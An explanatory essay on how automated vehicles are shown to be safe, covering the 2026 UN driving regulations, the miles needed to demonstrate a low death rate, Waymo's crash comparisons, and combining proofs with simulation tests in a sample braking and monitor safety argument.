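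The first international rules for automated driving also rely on a safety case. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

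Under both rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority can review the claims, arguments and evidence in the safety case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The system also can't rely on learning that changes its behaviour while it drives (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*), as the evidence would soon no longer match the system on the road.

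The rules rely more on the safety case, monitoring after release and audits of the company's safety management than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under draft guidance, no way of demonstrating the required safety level is presumed better than another, so a carmaker may include a proof but doesn't have to.

China's representative told the UN group that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also takes a careful and competent human driver as its standard.

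The United States generally lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN regulation would take effect there only through domestic rule-making. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft regulation to inform the government's position. NHTSA also requires reports of crashes involving automated cars, and in 2026 it applied to renew that requirement for three years in a streamlined form. Much of the public evidence about American robotaxis therefore comes from miles they have already driven.

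### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). To reject the rate λ with 95% confidence, a developer needs a record that would have had only a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

About 1.2 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. To show that its rate is below a tenth of that, it would have to drive 2.5 billion miles without one.

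A single death raises the requirement considerably:

| Deaths | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

The formula assumes that λ stays the same for the whole distance, but a software update can change it. The fleet of 4,000 cars from the earlier example drives 17.5 million hours a year, or about 350 million miles at an average of 20 mph, so it would drive 250 million miles in under nine months. But if the developer updates the software every month, each version drives only about 29 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the developer can conclude only that the version's rate is below about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

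The old miles are still evidence about parts that haven't changed, such as the brakes. They are also evidence about a new network if the developer can show that it behaves like the old one, but their relevance then depends on that argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old version causes 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles and there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a fault that raises the rate to 100. The expected rate is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate despite the old version's excellent record.

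### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, slightly more than the 250 million in the calculation. But Waymo says this is not enough to judge deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. If none of the three was fatal, the mileage would be just enough. If each caused one death, Waymo would need 646 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes motorways and country roads.

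For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

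Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes with injuries, from an expected 169 to 88. Waymo's software can do less to prevent these because they include crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate in this comparison because police never hear of about 32% of these crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

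Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo reports that their paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The newer figures use the same method, but the journal's reviewers did not check them.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover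 a later period and a different type of crash.

On 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal". The word fairly describes the evidence that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The figures don't cover motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. The average human driver is also a lower standard than the UN's competent and careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says the comparison with average drivers can't establish whether its cars are safe enough, and it uses a safety case to decide that before each release.

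The figures also pool all of Waymo's software versions. At Waymo's overall rate, a version that drives 10 million miles would average about 0.11 crashes with a serious injury or death. A version ten times as dangerous would average 1.1, but would still have a one in three chance of having none. Waymo could notice the problem sooner from minor crashes, but only if the fault causes those too. It needs other evidence to detect a dangerous update before release.

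### Proved and tested claims in one number

When a developer tests a whole car in simulation, any change to the software can invalidate the result. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the system into components, so that developers have to recheck only the claims that a change affects. Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a laser sensor's contract might assume that there is no rain or snow and guarantee that the sensor's error is small.

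Developers can prove a contract, test it in simulation or assume it. They write the proofs in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks them, and describe the simulated traffic and weather in the programming language Scenic. The tool then combines the contracts into a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and records which evidence supports each step.

The main example is an emergency-braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median (the middle reading). The radar may fail when the car ahead is narrow, the laser may fail in rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. If the true distance is 20 metres and the radar reports 20.4, the laser 19.8 and the camera 35, the median is 20.4. As long as the radar and laser are accurate, the median is accurate, whatever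 the camera reports.

| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough | assumed from the manufacturer |
| Laser is accurate without rain or snow | assumed from the manufacturer |
| Median is accurate if radar and laser are | proved |
| Median is accurate in all other conditions | tested in simulation |
| Controller brakes fully when the measured gap is too small | proved |
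| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount | assumed, with a probability of 99% |
| Together, these keep the car at a safe distance | proved |

The proofs settle the perception question for 35% of the scenarios, so the tool can spend all its testing time on the other 65%. To combine two contracts that hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, it uses the rule

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

The rule adds the probabilities of failure, so it is valid even if the two failures tend to happen together. If perception is accurate with a probability of at least 95.59% and the brakes work with a probability of at least 99%, the probability that either fails is at most 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%. The system therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 94.59%. Vin and colleagues report this result after eight hours of testing. Without the sensor guarantees, the same testing time gave only 91.55%.

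Both results have a confidence of 99.8%, which the tool calculates by multiplying the confidence levels of separate pieces of evidence (99.9% × 99.9%). This step does require the pieces of evidence to be independent. If one error in the simulator affected two sets of tests, the real confidence could be lower.

In a second example, a drone must follow a wall in wind. Proofs and assumed sensor guarantees settled 53% of the scenarios and raised the lower limit from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halved the possible failure rate. The proofs for the braking example took significant time to write by hand, while Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Developers don't have to trust Claude Code, because Lean checks every proof.

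These probabilities are far below what a car needs. A lower limit of 94.59% allows the braking system to come too close in one of every 18 scenarios. To limit failures to one in a million with 95% confidence, developers would need 3 million simulations without a failure. If proofs settled 53% of the scenarios, developers would still need about 1.4 million. Proofs save a lot of testing only when they cover most scenarios, particularly the rare and difficult ones.

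The results also apply only to the simulator and the mix of scenarios that the developers chose. The simulated camera gives the true distance plus a little random noise instead of using a neural network, so the example doesn't show how often a real network would be wrong. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work, but it can matter a great deal. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for removing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

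### A sample safety argument

A carmaker could use the same approach for a car with a learned driver and a verified monitor. Suppose the monitor runs on a small single-core computer with seL4 and has its own lidar. With the invented values used earlier, its detector finds every obstacle at least 0.6 metres tall within 50 metres. The claim is:

On dry, mapped roads at up to 40 mph, the car does not hit a stationary obstacle at least 0.6 metres tall in its lane.

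The last column of the table gives the best evidence that engineers could reasonably aim for with the methods described so far.

| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lidar records every such obstacle as the detector's model expects | tested |
| 2 | From a correct lidar recording, the detector finds the obstacle | proved |
| 3 | If the detector is right, the monitor's rule always leaves the car enough room to stop | proved |
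| 4 | The monitor's program follows the rule | proved |
| 5 | The kernel lets no other program change the monitor's data | proved |
| 6 | The processor, the compiler and the kernel's unproved code work correctly | assumed |
| 7 | The brakes engage within half a second of the lidar measurement | tested |
| 8 | No other device can command the brakes, steering or motor | tested |
| 9 | The brakes slow the car by at least 4 metres per second squared | tested |
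| 10 | The car detects when it leaves its operational design domain | tested |
| 11 | The obstacle stands still and is visible from 50 metres away | assumed |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that tests show failure rates of at most 10⁻⁷ an hour each for steps 1 and 7, 10⁻⁸ each for steps 8 and 9, and 10⁻⁶ for step 10. The rates add up to at most 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, of which step 10 contributes 82%. The proved steps add nothing as long as their assumptions hold. Steps 6 and 11 have no figure, so the total is valid only if both are true. A carmaker could lower the total most by working on step 10, while further proofs about the kernel would not change the total.

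The mileage formula also works for hours. To confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour with 95% confidence, the carmaker needs about 3 million hours without a failure, which a fleet of 4,000 cars would drive in two months. The carmaker must also be able to recognise a failure of step 10, for example by comparing the cars' records with weather data.

No step mentions the driving network, so the carmaker can retrain it without invalidating this argument, provided that step 10 doesn't depend on the network.

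The pedestrian who steps off the kerb with a mattress is moving, so step 11 is false and the argument doesn't apply. For people who cross the road, the carmaker needs a second argument, which does depend on the learned driver. The evidence would be simulations, track tests and crash rates like Waymo's, and the carmaker would have to review this second argument each time it retrains the network.
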